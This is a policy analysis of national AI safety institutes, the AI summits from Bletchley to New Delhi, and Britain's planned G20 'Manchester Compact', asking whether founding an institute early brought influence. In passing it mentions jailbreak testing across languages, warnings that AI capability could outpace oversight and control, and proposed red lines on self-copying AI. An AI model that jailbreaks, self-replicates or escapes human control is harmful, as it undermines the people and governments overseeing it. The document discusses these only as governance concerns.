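The secretariat for defence and national security and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate jointly steer France's AI safety institute. According to LNE (2025), the institute's three missions are to evaluate how reliable and capable models are, secure advanced models, and support regulation.

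The last of these sets INESIA apart from the British and American institutes. The EU's AI Act regulates many systems that are far from the frontier, such as software that sorts job applications, and INESIA is supposed to develop tests for all of them. Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, called this a "major difference" from other institutes. Covering so many systems also spreads INESIA's effort widely. Neither Inria's nor LNE's description of the institute mentions any arrangement with developers for early access to their models.

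INESIA's members still featured in the summit's programme. According to ANSSI, 19 international partners signed a paper on the cyber risks of AI systems, presented at the scientific conference on 7 February. Inria and LNE also planned a public ranking of language models in French, partly based on questions from the baccalaureate, the French school-leaving exam.

France had the right to host by November 2023, but its institute was only ten days old when the summit began, so the institute can't have helped France win that role. The order of events suggests that hosting gave the government a reason to launch an institute, as it had in Britain. The government could build on existing work, since Inria had been working with the institute's other members for more than a year and France had joined the institutes' network in November 2024.

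### India speaks for more countries

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was the first in the series held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The new title, "AI Impact Summit", emphasized what AI does for people who use it. India grouped the work under seven pillars, which it called chakras: human capital, access for social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, sharing AI resources, and economic growth and social good.

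India based its claim to speak for developing countries on this choice of subjects. Most countries will never train a frontier model, but they need affordable computing power, data in their own languages and people with the right skills. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reported that India presented itself as a counterweight to the United States and China. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), American officials in turn promoted exports of American chips, cloud services and models as a way for partner countries to build "sovereign" capabilities. A country that accepted this offer would have more computing power but would also depend on American suppliers, as British testers discovered that autumn.

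The lists of signatories give India's claim some support. Three African countries agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and seven signed in Paris. Twelve endorsed the New Delhi declaration, according to *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade. The embassy's list does not include Nigeria and South Africa, which both signed in Paris.

That list has 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Other totals differ slightly. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 endorsers on 21 February, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later counted 91, so a few probably joined after the summit. The endorsers include Britain, the United States, China and Russia.

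The text was easy to endorse because the countries mostly "take note" of voluntary products, including a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses that others can copy, a network of scientific institutions and a playbook on training workers. CEPA observes that none of this creates firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. Brookings infers from the American endorsement that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance.

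The wording may also have helped win signatures. The Paris statement called for "Inclusive and Sustainable" AI in its title, but neither adjective appears in the New Delhi text. The New Delhi text also leaves out human rights and gender equality, which the Paris text mentions. It twice promises respect for national sovereignty or national laws. I suspect India put a high value on getting everyone to sign after watching two of the most important governments refuse in Paris.

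### What remained of testing in New Delhi

India announced its own institute in January 2025, the same month France launched INESIA. Under its hub-and-spoke design, universities and other partners carry out projects within a national AI programme. This lets India draw on researchers who know its many languages and local conditions. The design is less suited to early access, because a developer might hesitate to share an unreleased model with several institutions at once. India was also not a founding member of the institutes' network, the testing group that came out of the first two summits, though it shaped the next two.

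The declaration's section on "Secure and Trusted AI" comes closest to the old agenda. In it, the countries call security important, but the means they recognise are "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that allow innovation. They also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmark tests and good practice that anyone can adapt. Evaluators could make some use of it, and a ministry that wants to check a chatbot before putting it in clinics might find it more useful than anything agreed at Bletchley. But the section doesn't ask developers to let governments test models, either before or after release. The declaration also doesn't mention the institutes, the international scientific report or the companies' safety commitments.

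### The four declarations compared

The table shows how often certain words appear in each summit's main declaration, using the texts from the UK government, the Australian government, Canada's prime minister and the Indian embassy. The counts exclude titles, section headings, lists of countries and annexes. They treat singular and plural forms as the same word and include compounds such as "risk-based" and names such as "AI Safety Summit".

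| Word or phrase | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Safety | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Frontier | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Testing | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Institutes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Developing countries | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Inclusive, inclusivity | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Access, accessible, accessibility | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
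| Voluntary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

CEPA's comparison of the Bletchley and New Delhi texts also found that neither "risk" nor "safety" appears in the New Delhi text. The Bletchley Declaration is the longest of the four texts, nearly twice as long as Seoul's, but length can't explain why mentions of risk fell from 18 to four and then to none.

The Seoul column understates how much that summit dealt with testing. Leaders put the subject in an annex, which uses the word three times, and in a separate statement ministers planned joint guidelines for safety tests. If the count included those texts, the sharpest break would come between Seoul and Paris, when Britain stopped being a host.

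More surprisingly, the Bletchley text uses "inclusive" most often and the New Delhi text never uses it, although critics called Bletchley's programme too narrow. The New Delhi text also never mentions "developing countries", although most of it is about what they lack. It discusses their needs in terms of access, which it mentions seven times. Word counts are therefore a poor measure of the priority a summit gave development, though the disappearance of "frontier" and "testing" does match what the programmes covered.

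### How much the early institutes kept

Just before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) observed in an Oxford policy memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, that each summit's focus had largely followed the host's national priorities. The Paris and New Delhi summits fit this pattern. France and India set very different programmes from Britain's, and no institute could make them keep the thresholds planned in Seoul.

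Politics had also changed, so it is hard to measure how much the host's choice mattered by itself. Scott (2025), in *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety*, pointed to new leaders in Washington and Brussels and to governments everywhere, including China's, that wanted AI for growth. A British host in 2025 might also have talked more about investment, but it would be unlikely to have chosen the same five themes. France also settled on its direction before the American election.

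The development partnership eTrade for all called the Paris summit a success that rebalanced a debate about risk, though it conceded that the summit's statement was modest and lacked two key signatures. RUSI's post-summit commentary concluded that supporters of the Bletchley process had wrongly expected France to respect it even as priorities shifted.

Some of that process survived away from the main stage, in the summit's trust track. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* says the track worked on improving three things that came out of Bletchley and Seoul: the institutes' network, the scientific report and the companies' commitments. Each gave the early institutes, or at least their governments, a different kind of influence.

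The network presented a joint test that week. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) records that Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. They examined how well models keep to safety rules in different languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), lists five kinds of harm in the test: violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules).

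All three leaders had institutes by May 2024, so an early start may have helped them take charge of the work. British testers could continue the work while their government refused to sign the summit's statement. The exercise affected how institutes test models but not what the leaders signed.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reached the leaders more directly. In a joint foreword, Britain and France presented it as a foundation for the discussions in Paris. More than 90 experts had contributed, and AISI had supplied the secretariat. Yet the Paris statement doesn't mention the report. The signatories instead reaffirmed their support for a new UN scientific panel, which could one day compete with the report. Delegates may have read the report and taken it seriously, but nothing in the texts they agreed to in Paris and New Delhi shows that they did.

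Company commitments are better evidence of lasting influence, because companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, whether or not France cared about them. But Britain and South Korea had set that deadline as hosts of the previous summit, and Paris set no comparable deadline for New Delhi.

Velasco and colleagues had proposed a way to keep frontier AI on the programme under any host. In a memo whose main writers include Henry de Zoete, later AISI's director, they suggested splitting each summit in two. A core group of leading countries would set the agenda on advanced AI, and the host would set a second, broader programme on AI in the public interest. The last, current and next hosts would plan together over several years, but each host would keep the final say over what its own summit produced. The suggested criteria for joining the core group were a country's AI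 capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its experts and its regulation. Founding an institute early was not a criterion, and India was listed as a likely member. The proposal evidently had little effect in New Delhi, where none of the summit's seven pillars was devoted to the most advanced models.

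## Britain's plans for 2027

Britain had less say over the AI summits once other countries hosted them. In 2027 it will host again, as president of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20's leaders to sign an AI agreement in Manchester that November, and he cites AISI's expertise as a reason to let Britain lead the work. By early December 2026 he had set out aims for the agreement but had not published a draft.

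### From the UN speech to the "Manchester Compact"

In *PM speech at UNGA*, Burnham (2026) told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he would put AI "at the heart" of the G20 presidency. He wanted to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", drawing on other countries' initiatives, including one that Norway had proposed that week. He said these standards would provide "the transparency and access we need" and make AI development safe. This wording does not specify who would get access, to which models or at what stage.

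His model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on principles and each applied them in its own way. But those governments already regulated their banks, and the crisis was costing all of them money. The United States also hosted the G20 leaders' first meeting on the crisis, whereas its current president sees no need for international rules on AI.

Burnham gave more detail on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* calls the planned agreement the "Manchester Compact" and lists four guardrails:

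- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third guardrail comes closest to what AISI does, but it doesn't mention government testers or testing before release. A company that hired its own auditor, as the signatories of September's White House accord have promised to do, could claim to meet it. That might make the compact easier for Washington to accept, but it wouldn't give AISI more models to test.

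### What AISI brings to the plan

AISI published its first contribution, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), on 12 October. AISI wrote that it wanted to work with developers and others on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. Companies would therefore try the practices first, and governments or standards bodies could adopt them later.

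AISI argued that new practices were necessary because risks now emerge while a company is still developing a model. Pre-deployment testing usually starts later, when the model is nearly ready for release. AISI explained the problem in a letter to Burnham, which it published on 30 November. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. A government tester who arrives a few weeks before launch would therefore examine a model only after months of internal use, and would never examine the models that stay unreleased.

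The letter also warned that AI could soon speed up its own development. AISI drew on its three years of research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. At Anthropic, the share of research tasks in which Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. At OpenAI, the average researcher managed AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour workdays each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year.

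AISI concluded that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI acknowledged that many of the figures were the developers' own estimates and that shortages of computing power or training data might slow progress.

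Burnham quoted this conclusion to MPs, so AISI clearly influences its own government. Its influence abroad will depend more on the draft standards. Downing Street promised that AISI would publish details of "new international standards for discussion" before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026. According to Inc. Russia, the letter describes them more modestly, as drafts of voluntary industry standards on monitoring advanced models, transparency about automated research, and risk management. They will become international only if others adopt them. Britain could start by seeking support for them in the institutes' network, which it coordinates.

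Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The offer may be more persuasive than a set of standards, because most governments can't run these tests themselves. The November budget allocated £500 million to frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, but Downing Street did not say how much would go to AISI.

### Dumfries House and the ten principles

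On 17 September, five days before the UN speech, King Charles III invited AI developers to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Korea Times' *The king and AI* (2026) says the guests included Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief; and Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Buckingham Palace said China was represented but gave no details, according to NDTV Profit's *King Charles III Urges Global AI Leaders To Establish Urgent Ethical Safeguards* (2026).

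The King asked his guests to agree on fundamental principles for AI and consider how to build international cooperation. Huang answered that each company should make its own products safe and hold back those that aren't.

The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, then ran confidential discussions on the principles. It published ten of them on 4 December, as IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reported. They include making AI safe, honest and transparent by design, and having people make the decisions with the most serious consequences. Under the principle closest to Burnham's plan, red lines on biological weapons, attacks on critical systems and AI that copies itself should require international agreement.

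The companies helped draft the principles, but none has formally signed them, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), which draws on reports by the BBC and two news agencies. The principles don't provide for enforcement or reporting. The foundation said they were not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, which may be part of their appeal. Head Topics' *King Charles and Tech Giants Set Out 10 Human-Centred AI Principles* (2026) quotes Hassabis praising the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about human values.

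James Arroyo, the foundation's director, credited the gathering to the King's "unique convening power". Britain would have had that power without AISI, so the guest list is poor evidence that the institute draws developers to British initiatives.

### Who supports the plan?

Executives at three AI developers have spoken favourably about ideas that overlap with Burnham's guardrails, though none was endorsing the compact itself. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now heads OpenAI for Countries, said at the launch of the principles that safety should set "the pace of progress". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thinks Britain is well placed to help lead work on safety guidelines, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went furthest, proposing in a November essay that AI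 laws include testing, independent evaluators and ways to manage the pace of development, as IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported.

The coverage of Burnham's announcements doesn't mention any other government backing the compact. Norway has its own proposal, and Germany issued a joint statement with Britain on advanced AI safety in June, before Burnham took office.

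| Text, 2026 | Who is behind it | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| UN speech, 22 September | Burnham | Britain will put AI at the heart of its G20 presidency |
| Best-practice paper, 12 October | AISI | AISI will work on best practice; developers need do nothing |
| Four guardrails, 30 November | Burnham | Britain will seek an agreement based on them |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December | The Ditchley Foundation, with developers' help | Nothing binding, and no company has signed |

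Few people know what form the compact will take, according to a Politico analysis reported by enikos.gr in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. One senior figure familiar with the government's discussions told Politico that Britain needed something like a "coalition of the willing", the name used for the countries supporting Ukraine. A second person thought success would be a huge victory for middle powers. A coalition could start sooner than the whole G20, but if the United States stayed out, it would lack the government of the country where most leading developers are based.

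### Trump's objections

Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. In September he wrote that the only control AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He prefers to let developers largely police themselves, and Butcher (2026) predicted in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that this would put the British and US governments at odds.

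The G20 can issue a declaration without the United States. In 2025 the United States stayed away from the leaders' summit in Johannesburg and declined to join its declaration, which called for AI to be "human-centered" and "development-oriented". The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* described the declaration as a sign that other large economies would go ahead without the United States.

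They could do the same in Manchester, but American absence would hurt Britain more than it hurt South Africa, because countries can pursue many development goals without American help but can't check unreleased American models unless the developers cooperate. Britain might win Trump's signature by limiting the compact to voluntary measures, as India did with the New Delhi declaration. The compact's independent checks would then depend on the developers' goodwill, which AISI already relies on.

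Britain's case is also weaker because Burnham would be asking other governments to guarantee independent checks that British law doesn't yet require. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Downing Street promised to pass alongside the compact, deals with essential services, data centres and companies that manage IT for others. The EU can already demand access to models on sale there, and Australia has said it will legislate.

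AISI's own access is not secure either. Burnham told the UN that AISI was working "hand in glove with the US and the leading labs". Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked two of those labs to withhold new models from AISI.

### The United States and China talk directly

Britain hopes to mediate between the United States and China, using AISI's work to support its claim to that role, according to an Economist report relayed by ПРАЙМ's *Economist назвал главную тему саммита G20* (2026). Burnham admitted that it would be hard to find a framework both would accept. He told the UN that Britain could be an "honest broker", but in the same passage he called it "America's closest ally", which Beijing may find hard to reconcile with neutrality.

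The United States and China also have less need of a mediator than when he spoke. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, neither of which includes Britain.

The governments describe the dialogue differently. The US said both sides agreed to call it by Trump's preferred term, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement a day later, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

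The disagreement may be only about the name, but talks on "super intelligence" suggest a focus on the most advanced future systems, while an "AI dialogue" could cover almost anything, including trade in chips. Until the two governments publish an agenda, it is hard to tell whether they will discuss the subjects of Burnham's compact.

If the United States and China agree on something, Britain could offer to extend it to the rest of the G20. That would be useful, but those two governments would have written the important parts. If their talks stall, Britain might have more room to mediate, but both governments would probably be less willing to sign anything in Manchester.

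### Geneva before Manchester

The next AI summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, five months before the G20 leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November. Switzerland's two priorities are prosperity and safe use. AISI's draft standards could fit under the second, but Britain doesn't control the programme, and Downing Street didn't mention Geneva in its announcement of the compact.

The two meetings also have different participants. Singapore and Kenya helped found the institutes' network and Switzerland is hosting the summit, yet none of the three belongs to the G20. Britain could use the Geneva summit to win their support for the standards before the Manchester meeting. But governments might agree to something vague in June and then see little reason to negotiate again in November.

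Burnham said the world couldn't wait until the Manchester summit to act. AISI warned in its letter that AI development could accelerate considerably during 2027, so standards drafted in December 2026 might need revision before leaders saw them.

### How to tell whether the plan is working

Politico's sources expected Britain to avoid any major move when it takes over the presidency in Miami, and to begin private talks instead. A quiet handover would therefore say little about the plan's chances. These events in 2027 should be more informative:

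| When | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, June | Governments outside the G20 endorse AISI's standards | The summit's text ignores testing, as New Delhi's did |
| Throughout the year | Developers write the standards into their safety frameworks | Developers praise the standards but change nothing |
| Each major American release | AISI tests the model in time, including Anthropic's next one | Washington asks developers to hold back models again |
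| Manchester, November | The United States and China sign a text that lets outsiders check unreleased models | Either refuses, or both sign a text with no such checks |

A weak compact that everyone signs would be the failure most easily mistaken for success. One way to judge the compact is by whether it would have changed Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos 5.1 from foreign testers. If a developer could still exclude every foreign tester without breaking the compact, AISI would be in no better position than it was then.

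## Does moving early explain influence? The cases compared

Britain's early start probably helped it test unreleased models sooner than other countries and spread its testing methods abroad. But starting early doesn't seem to protect Britain's access to these models, and it explains very little about what the summits discuss. These conclusions are tentative because there are few cases to compare and Britain had several other advantages when it started.

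### Ten cases side by side

The table lists the cases by the date each institute started. "Home developers" are companies that signed the Seoul safety commitments, plus Google DeepMind. "Access shown" covers only what a developer, an institute or the press has made public. The figure for the EU's setup funding comes from Araujo and colleagues.

| Case | Start | Published money | Home developers | Ground for access | Earliest and deepest access shown | Summit role |
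|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | £66 million a year | Google DeepMind (American-owned) | Voluntary agreements | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024, and reportedly Gemini Ultra before it; later, models with safeguards disabled | Hosted Bletchley Park, co-hosted Seoul |
| United States | November 2023 | $10 million a year | 11, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Voluntary agreements, White House review | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024; later, models with safeguards reduced or removed | Refused to sign in Paris, endorsed New Delhi |
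| EU | Early 2024 | €46.5 million for setup | Mistral AI | Law, for models on the market | Mythos 5, by September 2026, after release and by its cybersecurity agency; depth unknown | Agreed to all four declarations |
| Japan | February 2024 | Unclear | None | Arrangement with Anthropic | "Early access", model and depth unknown | Took part, hosted none |
| Singapore | May 2024 | $37 million in 2022, for the earlier centre | None | Not public | None confirmed | Took part, hosted none |
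| South Korea | By November 2024 | $7.2 million over four years, for one programme | Naver, Samsung | Not public | None confirmed | Co-hosted Seoul |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Cohere | Not public | None confirmed | Took part, hosted none |
| France | January 2025 | Unclear | Mistral AI | Not public | None confirmed | Hosted Paris |
| India | January 2025 (announced) | Unclear | None | Not public | None confirmed | Co-chaired Paris, hosted New Delhi |
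| Australia | November 2025 (announced) | A$29.8 million over four years | None | Memorandum with Anthropic | None confirmed | Took part, hosted none |

Almost all these institutes need developers' consent to test models. The EU is the exception, and Australia plans to become another. Only Britain and the United States have confirmed tests of named models before release, and they started in the same month.

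The last column follows a different pattern, since a country evidently didn't need an established institute to host a summit. Britain launched its institute on the final day of its first summit, South Korea had none when it co-hosted the Seoul summit, and France's was ten days old when its summit opened. India had announced its institute about a year before the New Delhi summit.

### The argument for starting early

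From the start, the British government wanted its institute to have influence abroad. The founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, said the institute's evidence would "lay the foundations for technically grounded international governance". In May 2024 Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said the institute's new San Francisco office would help other countries "tap into our expertise". She also linked the office to her plan for new international standards, which she meant to discuss in Seoul that week, BusinessCloud reported.

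Supporters of the early-mover claim can point to the trust that repeated tests build, but that trust hasn't guaranteed AISI access to new models. A developer that has shared one model, received useful findings and seen nothing leak has a reason to share the next. AISI has had more opportunities to earn this trust than any other institute outside the United States. Its first test that a developer confirmed was of an Anthropic model, yet Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it after two years of cooperation.

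An early start also let AISI hire scarce specialists before most other governments were looking for them. Donelan said Britain had built the world's leading government AI research team in "just over a year". This advantage may fade, since people change jobs. Australia's institute has hired former AISI staff, gaining some of AISI's experience without taking years to build it.

The best evidence that moving early brings influence is the spread of Inspect, AISI's testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States, and think it could become the field's standard tool. Once an institute has trained its staff on one tool and stored its old results in that tool's format, switching takes a lot of work, so the first good tool has an advantage over a slightly better one that comes later.

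American methods have spread too. Araujo and colleagues note that Japan aligned its AI guidelines for business with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and the institutes' network based its first joint guidance on another NIST document. NIST published the framework in 2023, before either institute existed. So publishing first seems to help, whether the publisher is a new institute or an older agency.

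Finally, countries that founded institutes early may get a place in every later forum. Britain coordinates the institutes' network and provides staff for the international scientific report. But Australia helped found the network a year before it announced an institute. The United States can also claim credit for the network, since CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* attributes its launch to Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary.

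Cavanaugh and Camilleri also say that ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help. The announcement they link to covers the Seoul agreement on the network, which nine other countries and the EU joined, and not all of them had an institute at the time. The count is therefore too high, but Britain's example clearly spread. A government can still copy the institution without siding with Britain afterwards, as France showed in Paris.

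### What research on first movers suggests

Political science research on early movers long predates AI institutes. Much of it starts from a coordination problem, in which every country gains from using one standard but each would prefer its own.

Suppose Britain and Canada each have a format for reporting test results. Each country gets two points if both use its format, one point if both use the other's, and nothing if they use different ones. If Britain publishes first and can't easily change, Canada gets one point by copying and nothing by keeping its own format, so it copies and Britain gets two points. Britain would get the extra point even if the countries were equally rich and skilled, because it published first.

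Access to models works differently. Anthropic can give a model to both Britain and Australia, and its decision about Australia doesn't depend on whether the two countries use the same format. A latecomer can therefore get access without displacing anyone. Early institutes may still have an edge, because a developer has limited staff to support outside testers and may prefer those it already knows.

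Büthe and Mattli, in *The New Global Rulers*, studied who influences the global rules that technical bodies write. They surveyed businesses in several countries and industries, focusing on the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which produce 85% of international product standards. They found that a state's influence depended on whether its domestic standard-setters could provide information in time and speak with a single voice, not on its economic power. In *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, they add that ISO and IEC procedures reward early involvement.

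These findings support the early-mover claim only when a country arrives early at the body that will write the rule and its own experts agree. AISI met only part of that condition in its first year. According to Araujo and colleagues, Britain left formal standard-setting to the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads, while AISI developed tests. AISI's 2026 paper on best practice, which could later feed into formal standards, moves it closer to the standard-setting that Büthe and Mattli describe.

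The theory also fits best where one organisation dominates. The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011) explains that a single private body often has almost no competitors in its field, so its standard becomes the global rule. AI testing has no such body yet. The institutes' network, NIST, the EU's Code of Practice and the older standards organisations all have some claim to set the rule, and a country that got involved early in one of them could find that the rule came from another.

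Jupille, Mattli and Snidal studied what happens after an institution is created. Their cases in global commerce run from the Mixed Courts of Egypt, which began settling international commercial disputes in 1876, to the World Trade Organization. They found that existing institutions were strikingly durable. This is a form of path dependence, in which an early choice makes later alternatives harder to reach, for example because governments would rather adapt a forum they know than build a new one.

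The AI summits partly fit this finding. Every host since Britain has kept the series going, and Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have agreed to continue it, but the subjects have changed with each host. If Britain gained anything lasting here, it did so by founding the summits, which it announced five months before it launched its institute.

Duncan Snidal, who worked on that study, also helped write Velasco and colleagues' memo on the summits. The memo draws on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits and on comparisons with groups such as the G7 and G20. According to the memo, the summits' subjects changed so easily because the series had no permanent secretariat or membership rules, and hosts typically chose both the agenda and the guests. As a result, little protected an early host's priorities.

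Other studies of the institutes describe them without testing the early-mover claim:

- The view of Araujo and colleagues that Bletchley shaped the American and Japanese institutes supports the idea that others copied Britain. It doesn't show that Britain gained access or votes as a result.
- The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* suggests that differences in funding may affect the institutes' relative influence. That favours technical capacity over timing.
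- *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) finds that Britain and the United States tend to dominate the discussion. It sees signs of wider leadership in India's summit and in the AI initiatives that Brazil and South Africa ran through the G20, all of which came from hosting or leading a forum.

The date a country founded its institution may not show when it could test frontier models, since founding an institution may be easier than equipping it to run tests. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. For some indicators, such as reporting incidents and near misses, fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements.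 The results are not meant as a ranking, and public information can miss what a government does in secret.

### Who gets access, and who can interrupt it

A fair test would compare countries that differ only in when they started. No such pair exists, but some come closer than others.

| Pair | What is similar | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and the United States | Start in the same month | Britain has more money, the United States more developers | Both tested unreleased models in 2024; a request from Washington later interrupted Britain's access |
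| Britain and the EU | Starts a few months apart | Britain relies on agreements; the EU has had legal powers since August 2026 | AISI tested a Mythos model about five months before any EU body is known to have done so |
| Britain and Australia | Language, intelligence ties, alliance with the United States | Britain started two years earlier and spends 16 times as much | Only Britain has confirmed tests before release |
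| Japan and Australia | No home developer, alliance with the United States | Japan started 21 months earlier | Both got Mythos in the same round, for cyber defenders; Anthropic credits only Japan's institute with "early access" |

The early-mover claim has the most trouble explaining the comparison between Britain and the United States. The American centre had no significant head start and has about an eighth of the British institute's budget, yet it has agreements with five developers, while the British institute has four. The US government could also ask OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers. The official reason Stan reports is that the companies are American, which has nothing to do with either institute's age or skill.

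Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, measured from the first report of the request to the first report of its reversal. By then AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for 40 days.

But home-state leverage can't explain why AISI gets more access than other foreign institutes. Japan, Australia and Canada are also American allies, yet in April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States that had Mythos for safety testing. Technical capacity seems to explain the difference among these allies better, and Britain's early start probably helped it build that capacity sooner. AISI had nearly two and a half years to develop tests, hire staff and learn how each developer works before the models with the most worrying cyber capabilities arrived.

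The two explanations may therefore apply to different decisions. The US government can decide whether an American developer may share a model abroad, and the developer can then decide which foreign institutes are worth working with. Moving early helps Britain with the second decision but gives it no say in the first.

The EU case doesn't yet show whether legal power works better, because the Commission isn't publicly known to have compelled any developer to share a model. If the AI Office formally demands a model that a developer wants to withhold, the outcome will be much better evidence.

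### Who sets the agenda

The claim that moving early brings influence fits the summits less well. The Seoul summit added innovation and inclusivity to the programme under a co-host with no institute, and France and India moved it still further from testing. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, also see France and others as moving the summits away from safety. They trace the idea of an institute to the Bletchley Declaration, which doesn't mention one.

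Japan led the G7's Hiroshima Process on AI while it held the group's presidency in 2023, but did not found its institute until February 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues. As with the AI summits, holding the chair was enough to put AI on the agenda.

A host's skill may still affect what it can achieve. Velasco and colleagues argue that the early summits benefited from hosts with expertise in advanced AI safety, which later hosts might lack. Expertise may well have helped Britain draft a precise statement on testing. But most of it was in a taskforce only a few months old, and one of the memo's main writers now runs AISI. The expertise also did not preserve Britain's priorities once France took over as chair.

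Britain has also influenced international AI rules without AISI. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes Britain's part in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first treaty on AI. The Alan Turing Institute began working with the Council in 2020, three years before AISI existed, and the Council adopted the institute's method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Crediting AISI with all of Britain's diplomatic successes since 2023 would therefore exaggerate its contribution.

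The early institutes do keep some influence over the technical agenda, which leaders rarely discuss. Their staff choose what to test jointly and how to report the results, as British, Japanese and Singaporean testers did while the Paris summit followed a different agenda. This work resembles the coordination problem more than a summit does, and an early start helps more with it than at a summit.

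### Britain's other advantages

Britain had many of its advantages at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered.

The Indian Express describes Britain as having no major AI developer, which is true only if Google DeepMind counts as American. DeepMind's London headquarters may explain why British testing began, but not why it spread to Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which is based in Britain.

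AISI's ties to the intelligence agency GCHQ probably help it design tests that need secret knowledge, and may make American officials more comfortable with it. But Australia and Canada belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with Britain and the United States, and neither is confirmed to have tested a model before release. Intelligence ties alone are therefore probably not enough to get an institute early access.

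NDTV Profit calls AISI the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the leading models. The effect of its funding can't be separated from the effect of its timing, because the same government chose to start early and spend heavily. Both choices may reflect how much Sunak cared about the subject. Velasco and colleagues concede that determined leaders may explain part of the early summits' success. A prime minister with the same determination but no institute might have achieved much of what Britain did in 2023.

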